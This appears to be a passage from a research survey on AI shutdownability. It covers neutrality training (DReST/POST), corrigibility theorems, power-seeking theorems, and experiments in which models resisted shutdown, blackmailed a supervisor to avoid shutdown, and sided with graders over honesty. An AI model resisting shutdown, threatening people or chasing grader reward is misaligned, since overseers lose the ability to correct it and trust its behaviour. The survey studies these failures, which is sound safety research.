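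The rule stops the agent from giving anything up to delay its shutdown, but not from doing something useful that also happens to delay it. Successors are a problem here, as they were for indifferent agents. Replying to a reader of the online version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that POST by itself doesn't stop an agent from creating subagents if that looks worthwhile at every possible trajectory length. The defender adds that exact copies would also be neutral, and that the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

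### Training an agent to be neutral

An ordinary reward would teach the agent to prefer whichever length pays more. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, instead use a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays many rounds in worlds that look identical and can't remember its earlier choices. When it collects a coin worth c, its reward is

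λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the λ in AUP, and i is the number of the current round. The term a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. The term m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose. Dividing by m removes the advantage of a longer run.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has played ten rounds, eight of them long and two short. If it collects everything available in round 11, its reward is 0.9³, or about 0.73, for a long run and 0.9⁻³, or about 1.37, for a short one. The reward is always higher for the length it has chosen less often. Because the agent can't remember which length that is, its best strategy is to choose either length with equal probability.

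Two scores measure the result. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run. Neutrality measures how randomly the agent chooses that length, from 0 for an agent that always makes the same choice to 1 for an even split between two lengths. Thornley et al. prove in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* that any policy that maximises the DReST reward over more than one round gets the highest possible score on both.

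Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 gridworlds that the agents hadn't seen. For a later version of the paper, they also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices between shorter and longer runs. The table compares DReST with an ordinary reward for PPO and A2C, and with the original model for Qwen and Llama.

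| | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Qwen | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.998 |
| Llama | 0.944 | 1.000 | 0.709 | 0.999 |

The DReST agents scored higher on Usefulness than the ordinary agents in gridworlds outside the training set, which surprised the researchers. The ordinary agents had done better on the training worlds, so acting randomly probably kept the DReST agents from memorising those worlds. The DReST agents' Neutrality score of 0.75 was far from perfect. An agent that chooses one of two lengths about 79% of the time would get the same score.

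The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also tested whether the language models followed the rule about uncertain shutdown times, which their training hadn't covered. In 500 prompts, a model could reduce its chance of an early shutdown, but doing so would lower its score at every length. DReST training lowered the average probability of this choice from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. That is a real improvement, but an agent that satisfied Neutrality+ would never make this choice. Llama also became less likely to influence its shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length, so it seems to have learned a cruder rule than the one in the theorem.

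POST is supposed to be a failsafe for agents that have learned bad goals, so it matters whether it would be easier to instil than good goals. Thornley argues that it would be, because trainers can always see how long a run lasted and so can reward POST accurately, and because a simple condition should carry over well to new situations. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing POST with other conditions.

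### The objection about lost performance

Thorstad argues that neutrality makes agents achieve much less and that the Usefulness score does not reflect this loss. In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and uses the extra time to collect every coin. A neutral agent presses it only half the time. Both agents get a perfect Usefulness score, because each collects as much as it can in the time it has, but the ordinary agent collects more coins. Adding coins that an agent can reach only in a five-step run can make the neutral agent's loss arbitrarily large.

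Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, and that either way they would be better off not paying their taxes. The mistake is to treat the outcome as fixed when it depends on the choice.

A perfectly neutral agent can fall short of the ordinary agent by any number of coins, but only by a limited proportion. With two lengths to choose from, it takes the better one half the time, so it gets at least half as many coins as the ordinary agent. With ten lengths, it might get only a tenth as many.

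Part of the loss is deliberate. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins is closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. They chose the other measure because an agent that maximised the total would always prefer the longer run, which would make it liable to resist shutdown.

The other part of the reply is that gridworlds exaggerate the loss. In a gridworld, the agent chooses exactly how long it runs. In the real world, almost any action leaves several shutdown times possible, so Neutrality+ applies, and an agent that follows it doesn't choose at random. It works as hard as a person who is certain that they can't affect when they will die. Thornley argues that such an agent would be useful in the ordinary sense. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this but haven't yet.

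This reply seems right about the coin tosses, but it doesn't fully remove the drawback. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a neutral robot won't take a minute to recharge just to keep going. Its designers would have to define shutdown more narrowly or have somebody else plug it in.

### Ranking obedience above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) divides the agent's utility function into five parts. In order of priority, they reward waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The low-impact part is a version of AUP for agents that are unsure what state the world is in. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five parts, with weights far enough apart that a gain on a lower-priority part can't make up for a loss on a higher-priority one.

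Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1, and the weights for approval, truth and low impact are 50, 25 and 21. The approval part is +1 if the agent waits and −1 if it acts on its own, so acting lowers its total by 100. It could gain at most 50 + 21 + 20 = 91 from the truth, impact and task parts, so it waits.

Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game with private information, such an agent, under every optimal policy, waits for approval, preserves the switch, sends only true messages and minimizes its impact, and pursues the task only after meeting these requirements. Garber and colleagues had shown that an ideal assistant with private information may bypass a rational person. Nayebi's agent doesn't, regardless of what each side knows or how often the person makes mistakes, because no payoff from the task is large enough to make it rank the task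 above these requirements.

Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average. Nayebi rules this out for a single round by assuming that the person refuses any action that looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself is harmless on average. The expected benefit is then at least zero.

A real agent would have to learn the five parts, and would do so imperfectly. For a single round, Nayebi bounds the probability of a safety failure by C(p + 4m), where p is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, m is the error in its learned utility, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, C is at best about 1.2, so if p and m are both 0.01, the probability of failure is at most about 6%. The abstract describes m as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires the error to be below m in every possible situation. This is much harder to meet,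 because a system can be accurate on average but badly wrong in the rare cases that matter most for safety.

### The guarantee over many rounds

Nayebi extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and create other agents. The new agents are obedient because the model defines creating one as copying the five parts exactly. This avoids the problem that made utility indifference fail, but it assumes that the agent can't create a successor in any other way.

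The extended theorem applies only to agents that give future rewards very little weight. The discount factor, γ, is how much a reward in the next round counts compared with the same reward now. The theorem requires every safety margin, the amount by which a higher-ranked part outweighs the lower ones, to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward in one round. Because of how the weights are ordered, the smallest margin is always less than a fifth of that largest reward. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/11, whereas the AUP experiments used a γ of 0.996.

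The bound on failures also multiplies the error by the sum of 1/γ^t over the rounds, with t starting at 0. With γ below 1/11, this sum exceeds 2.5 billion after ten rounds, so even a tiny error makes the bound useless. The guarantee of net benefit is weaker still, because it requires the task payoff in every safe round to be at least the maximum possible payoff and allows no error. A better proof might remove these restrictions. For now, the multi-round theorem covers an agent that hardly plans ahead, which is not the sort of agent people worry will resist shutdown.

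One of the same paper's two failure results concerns environments where an action can permanently replace the agent's rewards with a larger constant. No single reward function can make an agent meet all of the demands of Soares and colleagues in every such environment. Nayebi presents the five-part utility function as a way round this result. But that function is a weighted sum, which is also a single reward, and the construction succeeds because nothing in its game can replace the agent's rewards.

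The other failure result concerns agents that attackers have altered. Nayebi proves that no computer program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any program, one can build an agent that misbehaves if and only if that program eventually stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Similar arguments apply to almost any question about what arbitrary software will eventually do, but they don't rule out verifying a particular agent designed to be easy to check. Nayebi also shows that if a checker looks only a limited number of steps ahead, a randomised test can give a reliable answer in a reasonable time.

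### How much useful work can each agent still do?

Suppose a company wants an AI to develop a cancer drug. BoMAI could suggest a compound, and it is the only one of the four with a theorem that compares its performance to a person's. But it would have no incentive to suggest an experiment whose benefits came only in a later episode, unless the operator rewarded the suggestion itself. An AUP agent could run routine tests, but it would incur a penalty for acquiring a large laboratory, because the laboratory would help it with many other goals.

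Nayebi's agent would need approval for every step. It also ranks low impact above the task, so it would give up the drug rather than make any change big enough to count as an impact, even if a person was willing to approve the work. The neutral agent would probably lose the least, because it could plan for years, buy equipment and work without constant approval, and would neglect only things whose sole benefit was keeping it running. But its safety depends on training that has so far only made small models less likely to interfere with their shutdown.

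Thorstad accepts that some safety measures, such as privacy protection, are worth a loss of performance, but objects to sacrificing performance to guard against a danger that may be much smaller than the designers of these agents believe. If ordinary agents would rarely resist shutdown, even the neutral agent's losses might not be worth accepting, and none of the four constructions includes an estimate of how often they would resist.

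## What do the theorems about unsafe behaviour prove?

The power-seeking theorems give the share of possible goals that would lead an agent to avoid shutdown. Nobody knows how well that share reflects the goals real systems will have.

### One assignment in five

Suppose an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can settle in any one of five states, one of which is being switched off. If the five states all have different rewards, there are 120 ways to rank them, and being switched off ranks highest in 24 of those, or one in five.

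Turner and colleagues prove results like this by swapping rewards instead of listing every assignment. If being switched off is best in an assignment, swapping that state's reward with the reward of one of the other four states makes the agent prefer to stay on. Each such assignment allows four swaps, and no two swaps produce the same result, because undoing a swap leads back to the assignment it came from. So whatever the five rewards are, staying on is best in at least four assignments for every one in which shutdown is best.

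The claim about "most reward functions" concerns shuffled versions of a reward function, so it remains true even when an agent's exact reward function is known and favours shutdown. Thorstad objects that an agent maximises its own values, not shuffled versions of them, so the count is little help in predicting what any given agent will do. One could reply that an agent with shutdown-friendly values was lucky, since a slightly different design could have given it one of the shuffled versions instead, but this assumes that small design changes act like random shuffles, which the theorem doesn't establish.

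Having more ways to stay on isn't enough, either. Suppose an agent can switch off for certain or stay on and take one of two gambles. The first gamble leads to state A with probability 0.7 and state B with probability 0.3, and the second swaps these probabilities. If the three rewards are 10, 9 and 0, switching off is best in four of the six possible assignments. When being off is worth 10, the best gamble is worth 6.3, and when it is worth 9, the best gamble is worth 7. The theorem therefore requires the larger set of options to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one, and Thorstad's Dreamland exploits this rule.

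Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by taking the best average reward the agent could get from a state onwards and averaging this over many reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, being switched off scores 1/2, and a state where the agent can choose any of four end states scores 4/5.

An agent doesn't always do best by going where it has the most power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one option scores 3/4 for power and the other 2/3, but the more powerful option is best for only a third of reward functions. Three rooms in a row would produce these figures if the agent could enter the first or the second, stay in any room, and otherwise only move forward. Entering the first room keeps all three available, but an agent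 that wants to end up in the second or third saves a step by skipping the first.

The theorems cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents who care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad points out that the argument for catastrophe needs something like this conjecture. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was trying to disempower them, but not why it would try.

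### Agents that don't maximise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the assumption that agents choose optimally. In its main example, the video-game character Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. His decision depends on an adjustable setting, which need not be a reward function. His decision-making is retargetable if, whenever a setting leads him to die, reshuffling it in a fixed way produces a setting that leads him to survive. If n different reshuffles work for every such setting and never produce the same result twice, at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

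The setting can be as simple as a number from 1 to 6. One of the paper's decision rules chooses death only if that number is 1. A "stubborn" rule, which chooses death whatever the setting, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But people want to direct a useful agent to many different tasks, and the paper speculates that learning algorithms will become more retargetable as they become more useful.

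The same reasoning applies to satisficers, which accept any outcome that is good enough. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and Pac-Man picks at random among those worth at least 5. In two of the six possible assignments, death is worth 0, so he always survives. In the other four, death is one of two acceptable outcomes, so he picks it half the time. On average he dies a third of the time, as often as a maximiser would. Any rule that depends only on the numbers gives the same average, even one that always picks the worst outcome, because each outcome gets each number equally often across the six assignments.

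Optimising less therefore doesn't, by itself, remove the tendency. This argument doesn't apply to a quantilizer with a human base distribution, because actions that people rarely take start with a low probability, whatever their utility. A uniform base distribution lacks this protection, so this failure result doesn't conflict with Taylor's bound.

The argument does suggest that the impressive actions in the base distribution need to be safe too. If most of the distribution's safe actions achieve nothing, designers may keep adjusting the quantilizer until it does something impressive. They would then effectively be sampling only from the impressive actions.

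The prediction can also depend on whether one shuffles rewards among actions or among the situations that follow them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose the other four lead to death. If rewards are shuffled among actions, climbing down is best in only one assignment in five, so the player dies under most assignments. If they are shuffled among situations, most assignments favour staying alive, so the player climbs down. To apply the theorem to a real system, one would need to know which kind of shuffling is closer to what changes when developers give the system a new goal.

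### Goals that fit the training

Training rules out many goals, because an agent with those goals would have behaved differently. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, examine the goals that remain. They assume that a trained agent has learned a reward function drawn at random from those for which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

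The theorem concerns an agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, so training did not constrain their rewards, and the swapping argument applies again.

1. The agent can visit the shutdown state only once, but it can return to some other states again and again. Rewards are never negative, so if the agent is patient enough, shutdown can be best only if its reward is higher than that of each of these states.
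2. Swap the shutdown reward with that of one of the repeatable states. The agent can now collect the higher reward many times, so it carries on.
3. If there are n such states, there are n different swaps. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

With nine such states, the share is at least 90%. The number of states that qualify depends on how much the agent discounts later rewards. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, any state that the agent can reach within 22 steps and stay in forever qualifies.

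The random draw is the weakest part of this argument, since it treats every goal that fits the training as equally likely to be learned. Krakovna and Kramar list it among the simplifying assumptions they want future work to relax. *The Veto Variable* observes that their result replaces an idealisation about optimal behaviour with one about the goals that fit the training.

Another assumption is that not every state has a negative reward. If every state did, a sufficiently patient agent would shut down to end its losses. The theorem also assumes that the shutdown state is absent from training, so it doesn't apply if developers train the agent on the same kind of shutdown it later faces.

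### When will an agent interfere with its button?

Thornley doesn't count goals, so the theorems in *The Shutdown Problem* don't depend on how common any kind of agent is.

Suppose the shutdown button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent can lower this to 20% or raise it to 80%. An agent that meets Thornley's conditions will reliably choose 20% if it prefers what happens without a press, and 80% if it prefers what happens after one. The central condition is that if the agent prefers one outcome to another, it also prefers a higher chance of the better outcome. The agent must also think at least one step ahead, have consistent preferences that don't depend on which other options are available, and not mind interfering with the button as such.

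Thornley's theorem does not cover the robot in the off-switch game, though the robot looks like a counterexample because it prefers to carry on but leaves the switch alone. The theorem assumes that the agent's action can change the chance that the button is pressed, but not what happens after it is pressed or left unpressed. The off-switch game breaks this assumption. An untouched switch normally means that the person approves of the plan, but if the robot had disabled the switch, the person's failure to press it would no longer be a sign that the plan was good.

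Thornley shows that a useful agent can rarely be indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, though such indifference might avoid the problem. Imagine an agent that runs for either a short or a long time and discovers between zero and five facts before it shuts down. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two. It must then prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, at most six are ties, and the agent prefers one run to the other in at least 30.

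An agent may interfere with the shutdown button even if it has to give something up to do so. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. Thornley shows that it would give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent will sacrifice more. An impatient agent would be safer but less useful, and Nayebi's multi-round guarantee has the same drawback because it covers only agents that hardly plan ahead.

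Thornley examines which conditions a safe and useful agent could violate. An agent that couldn't think one step ahead would be useless. Designers could train an agent to dislike interfering with its button, but it might learn to avoid only the methods they thought of, and still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. The dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually attractive opportunity. Armstrong's compensation method violates another condition by making preferences depend on the available options, but it has the faults Soares and colleagues found.

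The easiest condition to deny is completeness, which the results about ties and costs both require. In 2024, Thornley still reported finding "zero conditions" that a useful agent could clearly violate in a way that would clearly help. The later work on POST, under which an agent has preferences only between runs of the same length, is an attempt to show that completeness is such a condition. The failure theorem thus helped produce a safety result by narrowing the search for a safe agent.

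### What survives when the thesis is made precise?

Instrumental convergence is broader than any of these models. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines it for any agent that maximises expected utility and has a randomly generated utility function. Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose one situation over another if it offers everything the other does and something more. If the extra options improve the agent's prospects whatever it wants, it is almost certain to choose that situation, and will accept a small enough risk or sacrifice to get there. Survival roughly fits this description, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its death.

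Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney shows that, for such choices, no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict which of the two a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One situation lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the rest at 1/6.

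An agent that likes every outcome but one chooses the first situation, where it can be sure of avoiding the bad outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome chooses the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. So predicting the choice requires some knowledge of whether agents tend to like most outcomes or only a few.

Tarsney thinks convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of getting near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Such power would tempt most agents unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it had serious downsides. Convergence is much less informative about agents in a world with many competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out some attractive alternatives. Tarsney also doesn't argue that real systems will have random goals, or that one agent's power must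 come at the expense of others. For example, if everyone in a group of friends will go along with any pizza topping that one of them suggests, each of them has absolute power over the order.

Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow also considers an agent with random desires, and proves that in a one-off choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. But Gallow finds that the agent is somewhat biased towards options that leave less to chance, options that preserve its desires, and options that allow more choices later.

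The bias towards preserving desires is the most directly relevant to correcting an agent's goals. Suppose an agent will choose between a and b, and can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose a. It can then get a with its old desires, b with its old desires, or a with its new ones. If each of these is equally likely to be its favourite, it has a two-thirds chance of keeping its desires. This is a reason to expect an agent to resist when people try to change its goals, although Gallow stresses that the effect varies with the decision.

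The bias towards later choices explains the result in the five-state example, but it isn't a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Because many more plans begin with a round of roulette than with the safe option, the agent will probably play, despite a one-in-six chance of dying.

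Tarsney and Gallow disagree partly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow's agent may care about how an outcome comes about, so doing nothing while alive may be worse for it than being dead. Staying alive therefore no longer offers everything that death does. Tarsney leaves out preferences about the agent's own actions, and suggests that including them would rule out certainty about any choice but might leave the weaker tendencies intact. Gallow concludes that the thesis is "mostly false", with some grains of truth. Tarsney's verdict is milder, but neither finds that random goals alone make catastrophe likely.

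### The failure results compared

| Result | Quantifier | Main assumptions | Behaviour proved | Further claim it is used to support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | For most shuffled versions of any reward function | Optimal agent; the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one | Keeps options open and avoids shutdown | Advanced agents will gather resources at people's expense |
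| *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* | For most shuffled versions of any setting | Reshuffling the setting can redirect the agent's choice | Chooses from the larger set of outcomes | Increasingly useful training methods may produce agents that seek power over people |
| Krakovna and Kramar | For at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training | The agent learns one of these goals at random; rewards are never negative; the new situation leads only to unfamiliar states | Avoids shutdown in a new situation | Trained agents are likely to resist shutdown |
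| Thornley | For all agents that meet the conditions | Consistent, complete preferences; patience; no dislike of interfering with the button | Tries to prevent or cause the press, sometimes at a cost | Useful agents will often interfere with their shutdown unless designers break a condition |
| Tarsney | For most random utility functions, and almost all in some cases | Expected utility maximisation; one situation offers strictly more than the other | Chooses the situation with more power | Agents with a real chance of near-absolute power will be tempted to seek it |
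| Gallow | More likely than chance, given random desires | No kind of desire is favoured in advance; some results depend on the decision | Tends to leave less to chance, keep its desires and keep later choices open | Instrumental convergence gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe |

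## Do trained systems meet the assumptions of either kind of theorem?

The agents in both kinds of theorem have goals or decision rules that a researcher wrote down. A language model's goals, if it has any, come instead from its training on text and rewards. To apply a theorem to such a model, one has to assume that the model resembles the agent in the proof.

### What has to be true of the model?

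Most of the theorems assume something close to a utility maximiser. Thornley's conditions require consistent preferences, Holtman's safety layer requires an agent that searches through plans, and the off-switch robot has to compare expected utilities. A trained model may not work like this. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing language models as collections of computations that become active in particular contexts. Betley quotes the example of a pattern that makes an AI grab any trash it sees near the centre of its view. A model built from such patterns might protect its own operation while writing code but accept shutdown in a conversation, so both Thornley's theorem and the off-switch theorem would be hard to apply to it. Betley recommends this vocabulary as more useful, but doesn't present it as proof that models lack stable goals.

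The theorems also need assumptions about which goals training produces. Safety results assume that the model ends up with what the designer chose, whether that is a prior over human wishes, a compensation term or a lack of preference about how long it runs. People usually apply the counting theorems by assuming that the learned goal is something like a random draw. Both assumptions could be false, because training might reliably produce a particular goal that nobody chose.

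Even a system with randomly drawn goals might not resist being shut down. Thorstad points out that a system can have many goals, and staying switched on may help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. To predict what the system will do, we need to know all its goals and how much weight each has. The argument for existential risk also requires the system to resist shutdown when carrying on would cause a catastrophe, which would ruin many ordinary goals.

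Finally, the button and the person in the model have to match the real ones. In most of the proofs, pressing the button sends an unmistakable signal, but a real shutdown request may be a sentence in a long prompt that also asks for something else.

### What happened when researchers told models they would be shut down?

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. By Thorstad's account, they gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

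Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. With an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 resisted 0% of the time and o3 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% with an added instruction to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task, but fell to 2% with an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else in the prompt.

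Thorstad also reports a 2025 follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which eliminated resistance in three models by adding an explanation of how to carry out the shutdown. Resistance was also zero when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them. Grok 4, the model that had resisted shutdown the most, wasn't one of the three, so the follow-up doesn't show whether it would have complied every time.

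The simplest explanation is that the models were trying to finish the maths problems, so they needn't have valued survival. Their behaviour still fits the pattern of the coffee robot, which doesn't value survival either. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that trained systems sometimes do what instrumental convergence predicts, even though some people offer the simplest explanation as a reason not to worry.

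It isn't evidence for the counting theorems, though. The researchers chose a task that a shutdown would interrupt, so a resistance rate of 88% doesn't mean that 88% of possible goals lead to resistance. A fixed preference for staying on also wouldn't easily explain why adding one instruction cut o3's resistance rate from at least 88% to 2%.

The effect of instructions is somewhat encouraging for defenders of the safety results. These models understood that they were about to be shut down and were able to interfere, which makes their compliance more informative than MuZero's. The strongest instruction also resembles Nayebi's design, since both rank shutdown above the task. But Nayebi's agent has this ranking in its utility function, whereas the models got it only from the prompt. An agent with utility indifference wouldn't need the instruction, but these models may return to their original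 behaviour if a user omits it or words it badly.

Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from this work. It is a single study of a single task, no model had the opportunity to do significant harm, and the problem lay largely with Grok 4. Thorstad adds that most of the results for the other twelve models could even count against widespread resistance. That last point is persuasive only for the runs with explicit instructions, because without them o3 and GPT-5, which are among the twelve, resisted almost every time. The other reasons are stronger. A model that protects an unfinished maths test might behave differently if it understood that continuing would kill people.

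Thorstad also describes an Anthropic test in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This threat violates Soares and colleagues' second requirement, that an agent not manipulate its programmers. The test is an existence proof of a failure in a trained model, but one case can't establish how common such failures are.

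### Can designers train the property they want?

Assistance games are difficult to use in training because the assistant has to plan while unsure of the goal, and its designers need an accurate model of how people behave. Earlier experiments used fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a Minecraft-based game with more than 10^400 possible goals. One player has a house plan that the assistant can't see. Both can place and break blocks in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. They share a reward, which rises by 1 each time either of them correctly places or breaks a block and falls by 1 for each mistake.

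The AssistanceZero algorithm trains a neural network to predict the player's actions and the rewards, and uses these predictions to search through possible futures. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with PPO, the standard algorithm also used in the DReST experiments. The table shows the results with a simulated player that imitates people, on houses that weren't in the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
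|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The standard PPO assistant learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost reward, so it stopped guessing. AssistanceZero let the simulated player finish more of the house with about a fifth fewer actions. In a study with real people, it also significantly reduced the actions they needed, and its helpfulness ratings were nearly as high as an expert human's. When it made the walls too tall and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

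This advances the safety side by showing that assistance games can work at a scale where many people thought them impractical. The assistant's response to the broken block uses the same sort of inference that makes the off-switch robot wait for a person's decision. But the players could only move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing, so the experiment didn't test whether the assistant would let anyone switch it off.

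The assistant's prior was probably also good, because the training and test houses came from the same dataset. Yudkowsky's objection to Russell concerned an AI whose prior leaves out what people want. One could test that case by training the assistant on houses and then asking it to help somebody build a bridge.

A more direct approach is to reward good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) wrote realistic scenarios in areas such as health, science and education, and used reinforcement learning to strengthen traits including truthfulness, risk awareness and corrigibility. According to *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), an attempt to replicate the work with open models, the original training improved results on several alignment benchmarks.

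Samyani and Jozdien succeeded with one model, GPT-OSS-20B. After 100 training steps, each with 16 responses to 32 prompts, it did better in areas it hadn't been trained on and was harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. Two other models improved much less. They suspect that their synthetic scenarios weren't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

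So designers can push a model towards a chosen trait, and DReST training also did this with neutrality about shutdown. None of these experiments produced the exact property a theorem requires. They also measured behaviour, and a model can behave well in training either because it has the trait or because it has learned what earns reward.

### Has the model learned the goal or the grader?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to separate these explanations. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. The method has three steps.

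1. They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse.
2. Both copies work on the same coding tasks.
3. The researchers compare how often each copy uses a given style. If the copies follow the grader in both cases, the model is reward-seeking.

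The second authority is necessary because a model given only the grader's preferences might infer that users share them, and follow them to please users. The documents also avoid describing how AI models behave, so that the copies can't just imitate it. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

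They then applied it to versions of o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more, while choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

Another test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards completing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

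Højmark and colleagues measure the coding results in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On that scale, the gap for the late version is

ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91) ≈ 4.2

and for the early version it is about 0.75. In other words, believing that the grader rewards completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in training, but only by about 2 early on. The percentages aren't estimates of how often o3 normally lies, because reading about honesty made the early version break fewer promises under either belief.

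This counts against the assumption that a model learns the preferences its designer chose. It also makes the random draw in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem look less realistic. Reward-seeking is one of the goals that fit the training, and if reinforcement learning consistently favours it, those goals aren't equally likely. It isn't obvious how a reward-seeker would respond to a shutdown request. If it predicts that the grader will reward compliance, it might shut down every time in tests. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model's behaviour may be much less predictable without a grader, and that in the extreme case it might try to seize control of the reward process.

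More training on obedience may not help either. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets full reward, so training doesn't penalise it. One of Thornley's arguments for POST is that trainers can always reward it accurately. Accurate rewards prevent a model from earning more by breaking the rule, but they don't ensure that the model will follow the rule when it thinks nobody is scoring it.

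### Does more training make this worse?

The evidence that reward-seeking rises with training comes mainly from one training run of o3, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the trend in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, but didn't find it. Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in some important way, but the null result is a good reason not to treat reward-seeking as an inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

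The behaviour that training rewards also matters. Højmark and colleagues measured gpt-oss-120b before and after it learned to cheat on tests. Switching the grader's supposed preference changed the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating model's by 86.

Theorists have started to work out when training should make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures do this. *Physics of RL* analyses one possible pressure in a toy model and suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

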